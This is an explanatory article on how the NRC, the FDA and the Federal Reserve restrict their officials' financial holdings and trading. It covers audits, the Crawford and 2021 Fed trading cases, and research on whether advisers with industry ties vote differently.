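The ban is in section 5801.102 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the NRC's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994). It automatically covers the commissioners, the agency's inspector general, and everyone ranked above GG-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. Below that level, it covers posts the agency designates because their duties could affect public confidence in the agency's impartiality.

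The NRC (2026) updated its list of these posts in August 2026. In the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which licenses reactors, the ban applies to every post at grade GG-14 or GG-15. It also applies to resident inspectors, who work at the power stations, whatever their grade. In the finance office, it covers only senior executives and the team that works on licence fees. Press officers and computer staff on the ordinary pay scale are exempt. Most temporary advisers are also exempt, but the ban does apply to members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews reactor safety.

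The agency must publish its list of forbidden securities at least once a year. The latest edition it has posted appears to be the January 2025 update (NRC, 2025). It lists 193 companies and other bodies, and 34 investment funds.

| Kind of entry | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor owners, operators and applicants, with their parent companies | 137 | Duke Energy, Constellation, TerraPower |
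| Makers and sellers of reactors | 15 | Westinghouse, General Electric, Oklo |
| Engineering firms that serve reactors | 7 | Bechtel, Fluor |
| Uranium, fuel and waste companies | 34 | Cameco, Centrus, Honeywell |
| Energy and utility funds | 34 | Vanguard Utilities ETF |

The list names many subsidiaries, so the number of separate businesses is lower than these totals. Eight entries, for example, begin with "Entergy". The list also includes cities and public power authorities, but it forbids only their bonds that mainly finance a reactor or a low-level waste site. An NRC engineer may therefore own a City of Austin bond that pays for roads.

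A fund goes on the list if it specialises in energy or utilities and holds more than 25 per cent of its assets in companies that are themselves on the list. A broad stock-market fund is still allowed, even though it will usually own some Duke Energy shares.

The rule defines securities as "all interests in debts or equity instruments", which covers ordinary shares, bonds, options and interests held through a trust. It also covers short positions, which gain value when a share price falls. Without that provision, a reviewer could short a reactor maker's shares and profit by refusing its application. The rule applies to holdings of any size.

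The same ban applies to an employee's spouse and minor children. It does not apply to a spouse who has separated permanently, or to adult children, parents or siblings.

### What happens after a promotion

Suppose a GG-13 engineer reviews reactor licences and has a spouse who owns $10,000 of Duke Energy shares. The ban does not yet apply, and the engineer may even work on a Duke application because the holding falls within the general $15,000 exemption.

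On 1 September the agency promotes the engineer to GG-14. The NRC's *Prohibited Securities* (2022), the internal directive on applying the rule, sets out the next steps. The human resources office gives the engineer a certification form, which the engineer must promptly sign, listing the spouse's 100 shares. The spouse has 90 days to sell them, until 30 November. In the meantime the engineer must stay out of matters that affect Duke, because the exemption no longer applies. If the shares have risen in value, the engineer can apply for a certificate of divestiture before the sale. Once the spouse has sold the shares, the engineer can work on Duke's reactors again.

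If the agency adds a company to the list, employees who own its securities must report them within 30 days and sell them within 90 days of the list's publication. The same periods, counted from the day of acquisition, apply to shares that an employee inherits, receives as a gift or acquires through marriage.

Only the commission's chair can extend the deadline, and only for undue hardship. The employee must stay out of matters affecting the company during the extension.

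The chair can also grant a waiver that lets someone keep a forbidden security. If the engineer's spouse worked for Duke and held stock options that could not be exercised until the following June, the couple could not sell them by November. The chair could let them keep the options until June, and they would then have 90 days to dispose of them. The engineer would normally have to avoid Duke matters throughout.

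Members of the reactor safety committee, who cannot get certificates of divestiture, can also seek a waiver if selling would cause them substantial financial hardship, such as a large tax bill. But the chair may refuse if the member would have to step aside from too much of the committee's work.

### Why the agency chose a ban

In the notice that introduced the current rule, the NRC gave three reasons for going beyond the recusal that the criminal statute already required. It wanted the public to trust its impartiality and to be confident that staff were not using sensitive information to make money. It also wanted to avoid "widespread disqualification of employees from the performance of their official duties".

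The last of these reasons best explains why recusal was not enough, since the NRC deals with the same companies year after year. A safety rule for every reactor in the country would affect all the owners at once, and might disqualify anyone with a substantial holding in any of them. But the notice gives no figures for how often such disqualifications had happened, so it doesn't show how much work the ban saves.

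The present rule took effect on 12 July 1994, but the ban is older. According to the notice, an earlier regulation had "long prohibited" most employees from owning securities in major nuclear companies. The notice doesn't give a start date for that ban, and the agency has existed only since 1975.

The 1994 version dropped other members of an employee's household from the ban but added specialised funds. New staff got 90 days to comply instead of 30, while people who owned a newly listed security lost most of the year they had previously been given to sell it. The NRC also stopped requiring covered employees to certify their compliance every year, because the forms had "rarely revealed violations".

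### The 2021 audit

Twenty-seven years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC’s Prohibited Security Ownership Process* (30 September 2021) concluded that the NRC had no effective system for making sure that staff followed the rule. The agency could not show who had ever certified compliance.

The auditors worked from February to September 2021. They interviewed ethics lawyers, human resources staff and covered employees, and compared records of hirings and promotions since January 2019 with the lawyers' list of people subject to the ban. They then chose 60 employees who appeared to be covered and searched the agency's ethics database for their certification forms. They found no form for 51 of them. An earlier request for 171 forms had produced 14, and employees had completed five of those only after starting in a covered post.

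The auditors picked the 60 by judgement, not at random, so the 85 per cent who lacked a form cannot be taken as the rate for all covered staff. Some of the 51 may have signed a form years before, because the agency did not transfer the old forms when it opened a new database in 2019. A missing form does not mean that somebody owned forbidden shares, but without the forms the ethics lawyers could not easily tell who had complied.

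Much of the trouble came from confusion over who should collect the forms. Human resources staff gave them to new recruits but thought the lawyers should collect them from existing employees who moved into covered posts. The lawyers thought human resources should do it, because that office knew about the moves. The written instructions added to the confusion. They required employees to return the form only if they owned forbidden securities, but the form itself called for everyone to certify whether they owned any.

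The lawyers checked twice a year that the database listed the right posts, but people changed jobs too often for that to be enough. Employees were trained on the ban once, when they joined. Two employees asked for waivers between 2019 and 2021 for securities they had acquired in 2009. A former chair wrote in response to late requests of this kind that the agency announced the covered posts every year and that overlooking the announcement was no excuse.

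The audit cites one definite breach. An employee in a post covered by the ban had owned forbidden securities for five years, and learned of the ban only after a promotion to a job that required a financial disclosure report. The ban and the disclosure rules were separate, and some employees were subject only to the ban.

The inspector general's office made six recommendations, including clearer responsibilities, better checks, yearly training and a return to yearly certification. All six were still open in March 2022, according to *Status of Recommendations* (Rivera, 2022). A later memo with the same title (Virkar, 2022) declared them all closed on 1 November, based on the agency's response.

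The revised directive of October 2022 settles the argument between the two offices by requiring human resources to hand out the form, collect it and pass it to the lawyers, who keep it. But it requires a form only when someone first enters a covered post, so if the NRC did bring back yearly certification, it did so by other means. The August 2026 list of posts partly fills this gap. Everyone in a post it places under the ban must also file a financial disclosure report, so the lawyers should no longer depend on a single form that someone may have failed to collect.

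### What the ban leaves out

Even if every employee complied, the ban would remove only one kind of financial interest. The list covers companies in the nuclear business, but other companies can also gain from NRC decisions. Microsoft, for example, is not on the list, although it agreed in 2024 to buy the power from a reactor that Constellation planned to restart at Three Mile Island. An NRC engineer may own Microsoft shares, subject only to the general conflict-of-interest rules.

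The securities ban also does not stop an NRC engineer from hoping to work for a utility after leaving, or the engineer's spouse from working for one now. NRC employees do need written approval before they take paid outside work with a licensee, an applicant, a contractor or a law firm that regularly appears before the agency.

The list of forbidden securities does not protect anyone from being fired. Commissioners had separate protection under the law, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No president had fired one in the agency's first fifty years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

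Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, joined the commission in 2020 as a Trump appointee, NOTUS reported, and chaired it from 2021 until January 2025. The Senate confirmed him in 2024 for another term, which was due to end in 2029, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). On 13 June 2025 the deputy director for presidential personnel sent him a short note, quoted in Behr's *White House fires NRC commissioner* (2025), that dismissed him "effective immediately" and thanked him for his service. Hanson said the president had removed him without cause and contrary to law.

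Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that criticised the NRC for approving too few reactors and called for its overhaul. But after Hanson's dismissal, the American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that promotes nuclear technology, warned that arbitrary removals would create uncertainty and could delay the industry's expansion.

A year later the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss the heads of multi-member agencies without cause. The dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). NRC commissioners work for a president who has demanded faster approvals and has already fired one of their colleagues. The studies of state judges suggest that such pressure can affect decisions, though this does not show that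 commissioners now approve reactors they would once have refused.

The NRC's leadership and staff have also changed. Ho Nieh became chair in January 2026. In June, he defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that soaring demand for power required it to license reactors more quickly (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). The agency has fewer people to do that work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior executives and specialists, and had hired 59 (Bloomberg Government 2026, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*).

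Those who remain are rewriting much of the rulebook under the president's order. According to a September letter to Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents were under revision. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. The letter supported a more efficient agency but questioned whether the NRC had considered the combined effect of the changes on safety and independent oversight.

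## Drug regulators: a ban on shares in the companies the FDA oversees

The FDA bans its employees from owning shares in companies that depend substantially on the products it regulates, which generally means companies that get at least a tenth of their sales from those products. The NRC instead lists the companies its staff must avoid. Lester Crawford, who briefly led the FDA in 2005, later pleaded guilty to two crimes involving shares that the rule forbade. The ban doesn't cover the outside experts who advise the FDA on new drugs, so researchers have been able to study whether those with ties to drug companies vote differently.

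One official's opinion can move a company's share price. In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre wrote on LinkedIn that nobody had yet proved that a kidney drug directly helped patients. The drug's maker, Aurinia Pharmaceuticals, said in a lawsuit that its shares fell 20 per cent shortly afterwards, Newsday reported.

### The 10 per cent test

A Department of Health and Human Services regulation, *Prohibited financial interests applicable to employees of the Food and Drug Administration* (5 CFR 5501.104), bars FDA employees, their spouses and their minor children from having a financial interest in a "significantly regulated organization". Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), a company that sells FDA-regulated products is covered if those products made up 10 per cent or more of its gross sales in its previous fiscal year. A company with no record of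 such sales is covered if it operates mainly in fields the FDA regulates, or if its research or other business is reasonably likely to lead to regulated products.

The second part covers a biotechnology company that is testing its first drug and has sold nothing. The value of such a company may depend almost entirely on one FDA decision, so a test based only on sales would miss some of the worst conflicts of interest. Read literally, this part also covers a large software company with no regulated sales and one medical device in development, even though a company that already earns 9 per cent of its revenue from medical devices is exempt.

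The FDA also regulates food, cosmetics, tobacco, medical devices and veterinary medicines. Fluoride toothpaste, sunscreen, antiperspirant and dandruff shampoo count as drugs, according to the FDA's *CDER Hiring Fact Sheet for Prospective Employees 2023* (2023). When Crawford ran the agency, the products it regulated accounted for about 25 cents of every dollar American consumers spent, according to CBS News' *Ex-FDA Chief Pleads Guilty*. The ban therefore covers a much larger part of the stock market than the NRC's.

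The department issued the present rule in 1996 and amended it in 2005. An earlier conduct rule, still included in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), already used the 10 per cent limit. It let some FDA staff invest in companies that made no more than 10 per cent of their sales from regulated products.

### A conglomerate on either side of the line

Suppose a conglomerate makes jet engines and hospital scanners. Last year it had sales of $50 billion, of which $4.9 billion, or 9.8 per cent, came from scanners, which are medical devices. An FDA employee may own any amount of its stock without breaking the ban. But the general conflict-of-interest law still applies, so an employee with more than $15,000 of the stock normally could not review the company's next scanner.

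The following year, scanner sales rise to $5.1 billion while total sales stay the same. Scanners now make up 10.2 per cent of sales, so the stock is forbidden. The employee must report it within 30 days. To get a certificate of divestiture, the employee normally has to sell within 90 days of the date the report is due. The certificate is available because the shares were lawful when the employee bought them. According to the FDA, shares in the conglomerate's majority-owned subsidiaries also become forbidden, even those in a subsidiary that makes only engines.

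The company could also cross the threshold without increasing its scanner sales. If it sold part of its engine business and total sales fell to $48 billion, the original $4.9 billion in scanner sales would again make up 10.2 per cent.

The percentage is a rough measure of how far FDA decisions can move a company's share price, but it does not reflect how much stock the employee owns. An employee could hold $1 million of shares in the 9.8 per cent conglomerate, while a senior colleague could not keep a single share in a small drug company.

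### Pensions, funds and junior staff

An employee may keep a pension or other benefit from an earlier job at a regulated company, and an employee's spouse may earn one from a current job there. FDA's *Fact Sheet* adds that the benefit must not require the employee to step aside from duties central to the post. Employees may also own publicly available funds that do not aim to concentrate on regulated companies, as long as they have no control over what the funds buy.

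Junior staff get more freedom. Employees who do not have to file a financial disclosure report may own shares in a regulated company if they meet three conditions:

- The family's combined interest in the company was worth no more than $15,000 when they acquired it, or when the employee joined the FDA if that was later. This limit would rise if the government raised the general exemption for companies that are parties to a matter.
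- Any shares amount to less than 1 per cent of the company's equity.
- All the family's holdings in regulated companies make up less than half of its investments.

A laboratory assistant whose family has $60,000 invested could therefore put $15,000 into one drug company and $14,000 into another. Moving another $5,000 into a third would break the rule, because regulated companies would then make up 57 per cent of the portfolio. If the first holding later grew to $40,000, it would still meet the $15,000 condition, but the assistant could not work on matters involving that company.

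The commissioner can grant anyone a written exception in exceptional circumstances. The FDA does not count a gift, an inheritance or a marriage as exceptional, so an employee who inherits drug shares usually has to sell them.

### A test compared with a list

The FDA also publishes a searchable list of companies that meet its test and updates it every month, but the list leaves out private companies, hedge funds and many new companies, all of which the ban can still cover. Employees are responsible for their own compliance, so someone whose holdings are not on the list may still be breaking the rule. An NRC engineer, by contrast, only has to look up a company's name to find out whether a holding is banned.

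Without the list, employees would struggle to apply the test, because they would need to know how each company's sales divided up in the previous year. The results are sometimes hard to guess. For a complaint, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) checked dozens of companies against the FDA's list in June 2026. The list included Leidos, an information technology contractor, but not Corning, which the Center classed under medical supplies.

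A test covers a new drug company from the day it starts work, before the next edition of a list could add it. An agency that oversees a small, stable industry can manage with a list alone, but one whose industry produces start-ups every month also needs something like the FDA's test.

### Lester Crawford

Crawford, a veterinarian and food-safety expert, became a deputy commissioner in 2002. Ethics officials told him that he and his wife had to sell their shares in a dozen regulated companies. According to prosecutors, they sold their shares in nine but kept those in PepsiCo, the food distributor Sysco, and Kimberly-Clark, which makes some health products.

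He also held options to buy 41,500 shares in Embrex, a poultry biotechnology company whose board he had once served on. California Healthline's *Crawford To Plead Guilty* reported that he made $8,150 from exercising some of them in one year and $20,627 the next. He put both sums on his tax returns but left them off his government disclosure forms.

After Crawford became acting commissioner in 2004, officials asked about the shares again. He replied by email on 28 December that "Sysco and Kimberly-Clark have in fact been sold," but he or his wife still owned both. CBS News reported that the couple owned more than $25,000 of stock in each of PepsiCo and Sysco while he chaired a government panel on obesity.

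The Senate confirmed him as commissioner in 2005. He resigned two months later, in September, without giving a reason. In October 2006 he pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, conflict of interest and false reporting. Each carried up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine.

Prosecutors proposed a $50,000 fine, more than the roughly $39,000 the couple had made from the options and from dividends on the forbidden shares. The judge fined Crawford about $90,000 and gave him three years' supervised probation, according to Fox News. Crawford had filed seven incorrect financial reports since 2002, but prosecutors acknowledged that they had no evidence he had schemed to misuse his office for personal gain.

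The rule was clear in this case, and ethics officials applied it correctly in 2002, but they relied on Crawford to tell them what he had sold. Brokerage statements would have shown the truth two years before he sent the email.

### Outside advisers

Before deciding on a difficult drug, the FDA may ask a committee of outside doctors and scientists for advice, but the committee's vote does not bind the agency. Most of these advisers are temporary government employees, and the ban exempts them and their families. The criminal conflict-of-interest law still applies to them unless the agency grants a waiver. Congress relaxed the conflict rules for committee members in 2012.

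*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA acted in line with its advisory committees' votes in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When the two disagreed, the agency was more likely than the committee to favour approval. The agency also asked for fewer votes over time.

The case for using advisers with company ties is that the people who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies trying to treat it. Objections to the practice became prominent in 2005, when a committee considered three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for advisers without conflicts. Without the votes of the advisers who had conflicts, the committee would have recommended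 taking two of the three drugs off the market.

### Do members with company ties vote differently?

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004, using the conflicts that officials read aloud at the start of each meeting. At 73 per cent of meetings, at least one voting participant had a conflict. Committee members stepped aside in only about 1 per cent of cases.

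The researchers analysed votes on one yes-or-no question about a particular drug from each of 76 meetings. They compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes. Members with any tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug. For example, if 60 per cent of members without ties voted yes, about 66 per cent of those with ties would too.

Members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug, even though they might have gained from a rejection. Members with ties to the company that made it were, if anything, less likely to support it, but only 11 meetings could be used for that comparison and the margin of error was very wide. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA may have screened out the members closest to the maker, or that any industry tie may be a sign that a member is sympathetic to industry.

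Excluding everyone with a tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed the majority at any of them. Supporters of the FDA took this as proof that its conflict rules worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. The evidence is weaker than they claimed, because 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous and excluding some members could hardly have reversed those.

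*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the company seeking approval, called the sponsor, from members who also had ties to its competitors. It reported odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with ties votes for the sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The last column of the table converts them into percentages, assuming that members without ties split evenly.

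| Member's financial tie | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| Both the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| The sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

An expert who works for every company in a field may have no reason to favour one, but an expert who advises a single company has a relationship to protect and may have come to see the drug as the company does. The largest effect in the study came from this kind of working relationship, which a ban on owning shares would not prevent. The FDA has a separate rule for such ties among its own staff, which generally bars employees who file disclosure reports from working for a regulated company while they are at the agency.

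Newer research has been less conclusive. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, looked at 34 meetings of the committee on gastrointestinal drugs. About 15 per cent of voting members reported payments, and none of the factors they tested significantly predicted the votes. With so few meetings, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the 2006 study.

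Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the committee members who represent patients and the public. The FDA's conflict rules concentrate on direct ties to companies. Few of these members have such ties, but many belong to advocacy groups. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that 68 per cent of patient groups take donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and that 12 per cent get more than half their money from industry.

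None of this work shows that money changed anyone's vote. Companies probably hire doctors who already think well of their drugs, and such a doctor might have voted the same way without being paid. The studies of Pennsylvania and Washington judges were stronger because they followed the same judges as an election approached, while the FDA studies mostly compare different people. A better test would follow individual advisers before and after a company hired them.

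In the early 2000s the FDA also automatically barred anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, so the results are weak evidence of how someone with much more at stake would vote. The results don't show which votes were right, either. An adviser who had worked on a drug might support it because of the fee or because they knew the evidence better, and researchers would have to check how approved drugs later performed to tell the difference.

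### Conflicts in 2026

The share ban has barely changed in two decades. In February 2026, the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations, matched the 2005 version. But there have been several disputes over whether officials and advisers follow the conflict rules.

The most serious dispute over advisers concerned peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject hoping for better sleep, energy or healing. In July 2026 an FDA committee considered whether pharmacies that mix medicines to order should be allowed to supply seven of them. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, wanted easier access. The agency's staff advised against the first two, but the committee backed them anyway. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) called this highly unusual. By the end of the meeting the committee had supported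 six of the seven.

The Campaign Legal Center then asked the health department's inspector general to investigate seven committee members. It alleges that they had financial interests in peptides or in the pharmacies that mix them, and took part without waivers (*CLC Files Complaint with the U.S. Health and Human Services*). Before the meeting, Peter Lurie, who led the 2006 study, had said that the committee would typically exclude people with such interests (Schwitzer 2026, *The perplexing promotion of peptides*). The vote on the first two peptides was 8 to 6 with one abstention (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). Seven members could have decided a vote that close, whereas members with ties could not have decided the vote at any meeting in Lurie's study.

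Share trading by Michael Stuart, the health department's general counsel, raised the same problem as Crawford's. Stuart had agreed to sell his shares in 41 companies and not to buy shares in any company on the FDA's list or in a dozen industries, from food to software. In January 2026 he certified that he had made all the sales. The Campaign Legal Center found no record of sales in ten of the companies, including between $65,002 and $150,000 of stock in the drug maker AbbVie, but acknowledged that he might have sold some before taking office. NOTUS had listed Leidos, one of the ten, among the shares he sold.

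According to the complaint, Stuart also made between $1.06 million and $2.95 million of forbidden purchases while in office. Most broke only his personal agreement, because only two of the 29 investments the complaint names, Estée Lauder and the luxury group LVMH, were on the FDA's list. The department's ethics official noted on several of Stuart's reports that he was recused from matters affecting the companies while he owned the shares. The Office of Government Ethics still refused to certify one report because of "continued non-compliance with ethics agreement". By June 2026 Stuart had moved to an advisory post. Outsiders could find the purchases because Stuart, unlike Crawford, disclosed them.

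The ban covers spouses but not former spouses, so a divorce can formally end a conflict of interest. Bloomberg Law's *Senior FDA Official Under OIG Investigation Over Divorce, Assets* (2026) reports that the inspector general is investigating whether the FDA's deputy chief of staff used a sham divorce to get around the rules. His former wife is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in health start-ups.

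Disclosure has also been patchy at the top of the agency. Newsday reported that Congressman Jake Auchincloss complained that the FDA had not released financial disclosure forms for eight senior officials who vote on which drugs get priority vouchers. The FDA promises a faster review to companies that receive these vouchers. The ban also doesn't give officials job security. The lead drug and vaccine regulators left in May 2026 in a shake-up that followed the departure of the commissioner, Marty Makary, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Swaps Top Drug and Vaccine Regulators in Staff Overhaul* (2026).

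People outside the FDA can influence its policies without being subject to its ban. Alicia Jackson, who runs another federal health agency, publicly endorsed removing the strongest warnings from hormone replacement therapies. She held at least $115,000 of stock in a company that provides access to menopause treatments, according to Johnson and Roberts (2026) in *Top U.S. Health Official Backed a Medication Policy Shift*. FDA employees who must file disclosure reports cannot own any shares in tobacco companies, but Tahir (2026) reported in *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations* that President Trump bought tobacco stocks as the FDA was easing its standards for the industry.

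## The Federal Reserve: the trading scandal of 2021 and the rules that followed

Senior officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may not buy shares in individual companies. For most other trades, they must give 45 days' notice and get an ethics officer's approval. The Fed introduced these rules after news reports in September 2021 that the presidents of two of its regional banks had traded actively while it was fighting the financial effects of the pandemic. The Fed's inspector general found that their trading had not broken any rules. Two senior officials have since broken the new rules, one through a money manager and the other, by her account, through her husband.

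The Fed forbids some assets but relies mainly on controlling when its officials trade, because a holdings ban like those at the NRC and the FDA would not be enough. Those agencies oversee particular industries, so their staff can invest in others. But an interest-rate decision can move the price of almost every share and bond, and a ban on everything it affects would leave Fed officials with little but cash.

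The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates, usually at eight meetings a year. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors in Washington, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven regional presidents, who take turns. The presidents not voting that year still take part in the discussion.

### What officials could do in 2020

In 2020 Fed policymakers could own and trade most shares. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General described the rules in its investigation of the regional presidents. Officials could not own shares or bonds issued by banks, which the Fed supervises, or by the dealers that trade government securities with it. Regional presidents could hold no more than $50,000 in US Treasury bonds and notes.

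Anyone who knew the committee's most sensitive information also had to observe a trading blackout from the second Saturday before each meeting until midnight on the meeting's last day. These officials had to keep any security for at least 30 days but did not need approval for each trade. A trade they had authorised before a blackout could go through during it.

The blackout dates were based on scheduled meetings, but in March 2020 the Fed made major decisions between meetings. It cut interest rates by half a percentage point on 3 March. On 15 March it cut them to nearly zero and promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasury securities and $200 billion of mortgage-backed securities (bundles of home loans). On 23 March, after some regional presidents had raised the issue, the Fed's ethics office asked senior officials to consider not trading for a while. This voluntary blackout lasted until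 30 April.

### What Kaplan, Rosengren and Clarida traded

Robert Kaplan, the president of the Dallas Fed and a voting member of the committee in 2020, held large amounts of stock in individual companies and sold options on it. Someone who sells a call option must sell shares at an agreed price if and when the option's buyer chooses, and someone who sells a put option must buy shares on the same terms. Three of Kaplan's sales of General Electric shares, two on 9 June and one on 9 December, fell in blackout periods because buyers exercised options he had sold earlier, and the rules allowed these sales.

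Kaplan's public disclosure form did not show when he made his trades, because he had written "multiple" in the date column, as he had every year since 2015. In August 2021 the ethics office in Washington asked him to add the dates. He replied through his bank's general counsel that he did not have time before the deadline. The counsel had a list of the dates but did not send it to Washington, because the public might then have been able to obtain it. The list left out two trades and did not show whether the others were purchases or sales.

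Eric Rosengren, the president of the Boston Fed, did not vote in 2020 but took part in the committee's discussions. He invested in mortgage real estate investment trusts, which invest mainly in mortgage-backed securities. The trusts he chose invested heavily in securities guaranteed by government-backed agencies such as Fannie Mae, the kind the Fed had promised to buy. Large Fed purchases tend to raise the price of such securities.

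He made 42 reportable trades in four of these companies in 2020, up from three trades in one company the year before. He made ten before the Fed's announcement in March and the other 32 from 4 May, after the voluntary blackout. All but four were purchases, most of them worth less than $50,000. His disclosure form left out 15 of the 42. He also gave speeches that year about the risks the pandemic posed to commercial property. He later told Fed officials that the trading had been a "blind spot".

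Richard Clarida, then the Fed's vice chair, traded in the week when markets began to panic. According to *Report of Investigation on the Closing of 22-0028-I Board Trading Activity* (Carroll, 2024), he and his wife sold holdings in three stock funds on Monday 24 February 2020. On Thursday they sold a bond fund, moved the money into a stock fund, and bought back one of the funds they had sold on Monday. The next day Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, signalled that the Fed might cut interest rates.

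Clarida had reported Thursday's trades on his disclosure form but not Monday's. He explained that he had prepared the form by comparing his holdings at the end of each year, which did not show Monday's trades. He said the couple had sold because they wanted cash while the outlook was uncertain, and had bought after a sharp fall in share prices because he was optimistic about the economy. They usually rebalanced their retirement accounts about twice a year.

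### No rule broken

The inspector general's office found that the three men's trading had not violated any of the laws, rules or policies it examined. It also consulted government experts on insider trading and concluded that it had too little evidence to refer any of the cases to law enforcement.

The investigators still found that Kaplan's incomplete disclosure had created the appearance that he had acted on confidential information and had a conflict of interest. Rosengren's trading in mortgage companies had also created the appearance of a conflict. They made no such finding about Clarida, but they concluded in every case that the rules of the time "did not sufficiently support public confidence" in policymakers' impartiality. When the office first published its conclusions about Clarida, he said they showed he had gone "above and beyond" what the ethics rules required, according to Axios'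 *Fed watchdog* (2022).

The codes of conduct in Dallas and Boston required staff to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. The inspector general found such an appearance in both cases but closed them without finding a violation, so the standard had little practical effect.

The criminal conflict-of-interest law did not apply either, because buying mortgage-backed securities to support the whole economy was not a "particular matter". Powell's investments show how much the law leaves out. He owned 26 state and local government bonds, worth between $1.45 million and $3.05 million in total, when the Fed set up a programme to lend up to $500 billion to state and local governments. The Office of Government Ethics agreed that the programme was too broad to create a conflict. Powell did not trade the bonds that year.

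Carroll also examined five trades made during a blackout in December 2019 for a charitable trust that Powell had created. Powell's wife, the trustee, had asked financial advisers to raise cash for donations, and the advisers overlooked the blackout dates. The investigators found no evidence that either of the Powells knew the timing of the trades when they were made.

Publicity did more than the rules to end the three men's careers at the Fed. The ethics office in Washington received Rosengren's disclosure form in July 2021 and did not question his mortgage investments. Newspapers reported on them in September, and he left at the end of that month. Kaplan left on 8 October. Clarida corrected his forms in December and resigned in January 2022, about two weeks before his term on the board was due to end.

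### The current policy

The Fed announced new rules in October 2021. Most took effect on 1 May 2022, and the requirements for notice and approval followed on 1 July, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC formally adopts comprehensive new rules for investment and trading activity* (2022). Existing officials had a year to sell banned assets.

The committee reaffirmed the current version, the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on Investment and Trading for Committee Participants* (2022), in January 2026. Its strictest part covers the governors, the regional presidents and their deputies, the regional banks' research directors, and the managers of the Fed's securities portfolio. It also covers senior committee staff, heads of Board divisions who regularly attend meetings, and employees who regularly advise policymakers on interest rates. The chair can add others. The same restrictions apply to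 these officials' spouses and minor children, and to most trusts the officials or their spouses control.

The policy combines a holdings ban for some assets with trading restrictions for the rest.

| Asset | Keep it if already owned? | Buy more? |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified funds | Yes | Yes, with notice |
| Shares in one company | Usually | No |
| Funds that concentrate on one industry or foreign country | Usually | No |
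| Bank shares (under separate rules) | No | No |
| Treasury bills, which last a year or less | Yes, until they mature | Yes, with notice |
| Treasury bonds and notes | No | No |
| Individual company or local government bonds | No | No |
| Securities issued or guaranteed by federal agencies | No | No |
| Cryptocurrencies, and commodities or foreign currencies held as investments | No | No |
| Options and other derivatives | No | No |

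Officials also may not sell shares short or buy securities with borrowed money. A newly covered official has six months to sell forbidden assets, although other ethics rules may set an earlier deadline.

An official who wants to buy or sell a permitted security must notify the Fed's chief ethics officer at least 45 days ahead. Officials at a regional bank must also notify that bank's ethics officer. The notice names the security, the amount, and a window of no more than seven calendar days for the trade. The official cannot withdraw the notice. If the ethics officers approve the trade, a step called preclearance, the official must carry it out within the window. Officials must keep most securities for at least a year after buying them.

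The blackout around meetings now lasts until the end of the day after the meeting. During a blackout, senior officials may not trade or submit a notice. After consulting the chair, the Board's general counsel can also declare a blackout when markets are under stress. A trade that ethics officers approved before the stress period began can still go ahead.

A ban on betting covers a much larger group. Employees with access to confidential committee information, their spouses and their minor children should not knowingly bet on the committee's actions, through prediction markets or in any other way. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when the committee cuts rates costs 40 cents, an employee who knew a cut was coming could turn $4,000 into $10,000. A rule against trading shares and bonds might not cover that bet.

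### What officials and their families may keep

The policy bars officials from buying individual shares but generally lets them keep those they already own. A new governor with $5 million of stock in one technology company could hold it throughout a term, unless another rule or an ethics agreement required the governor to sell it. They would have to stay out of particular matters affecting the company but could still vote on interest rates.

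The Federal Reserve's *FAQs* give the example of an official whose father leaves them shares and bonds in the same company. The official must sell the bonds within six months but may keep the shares.

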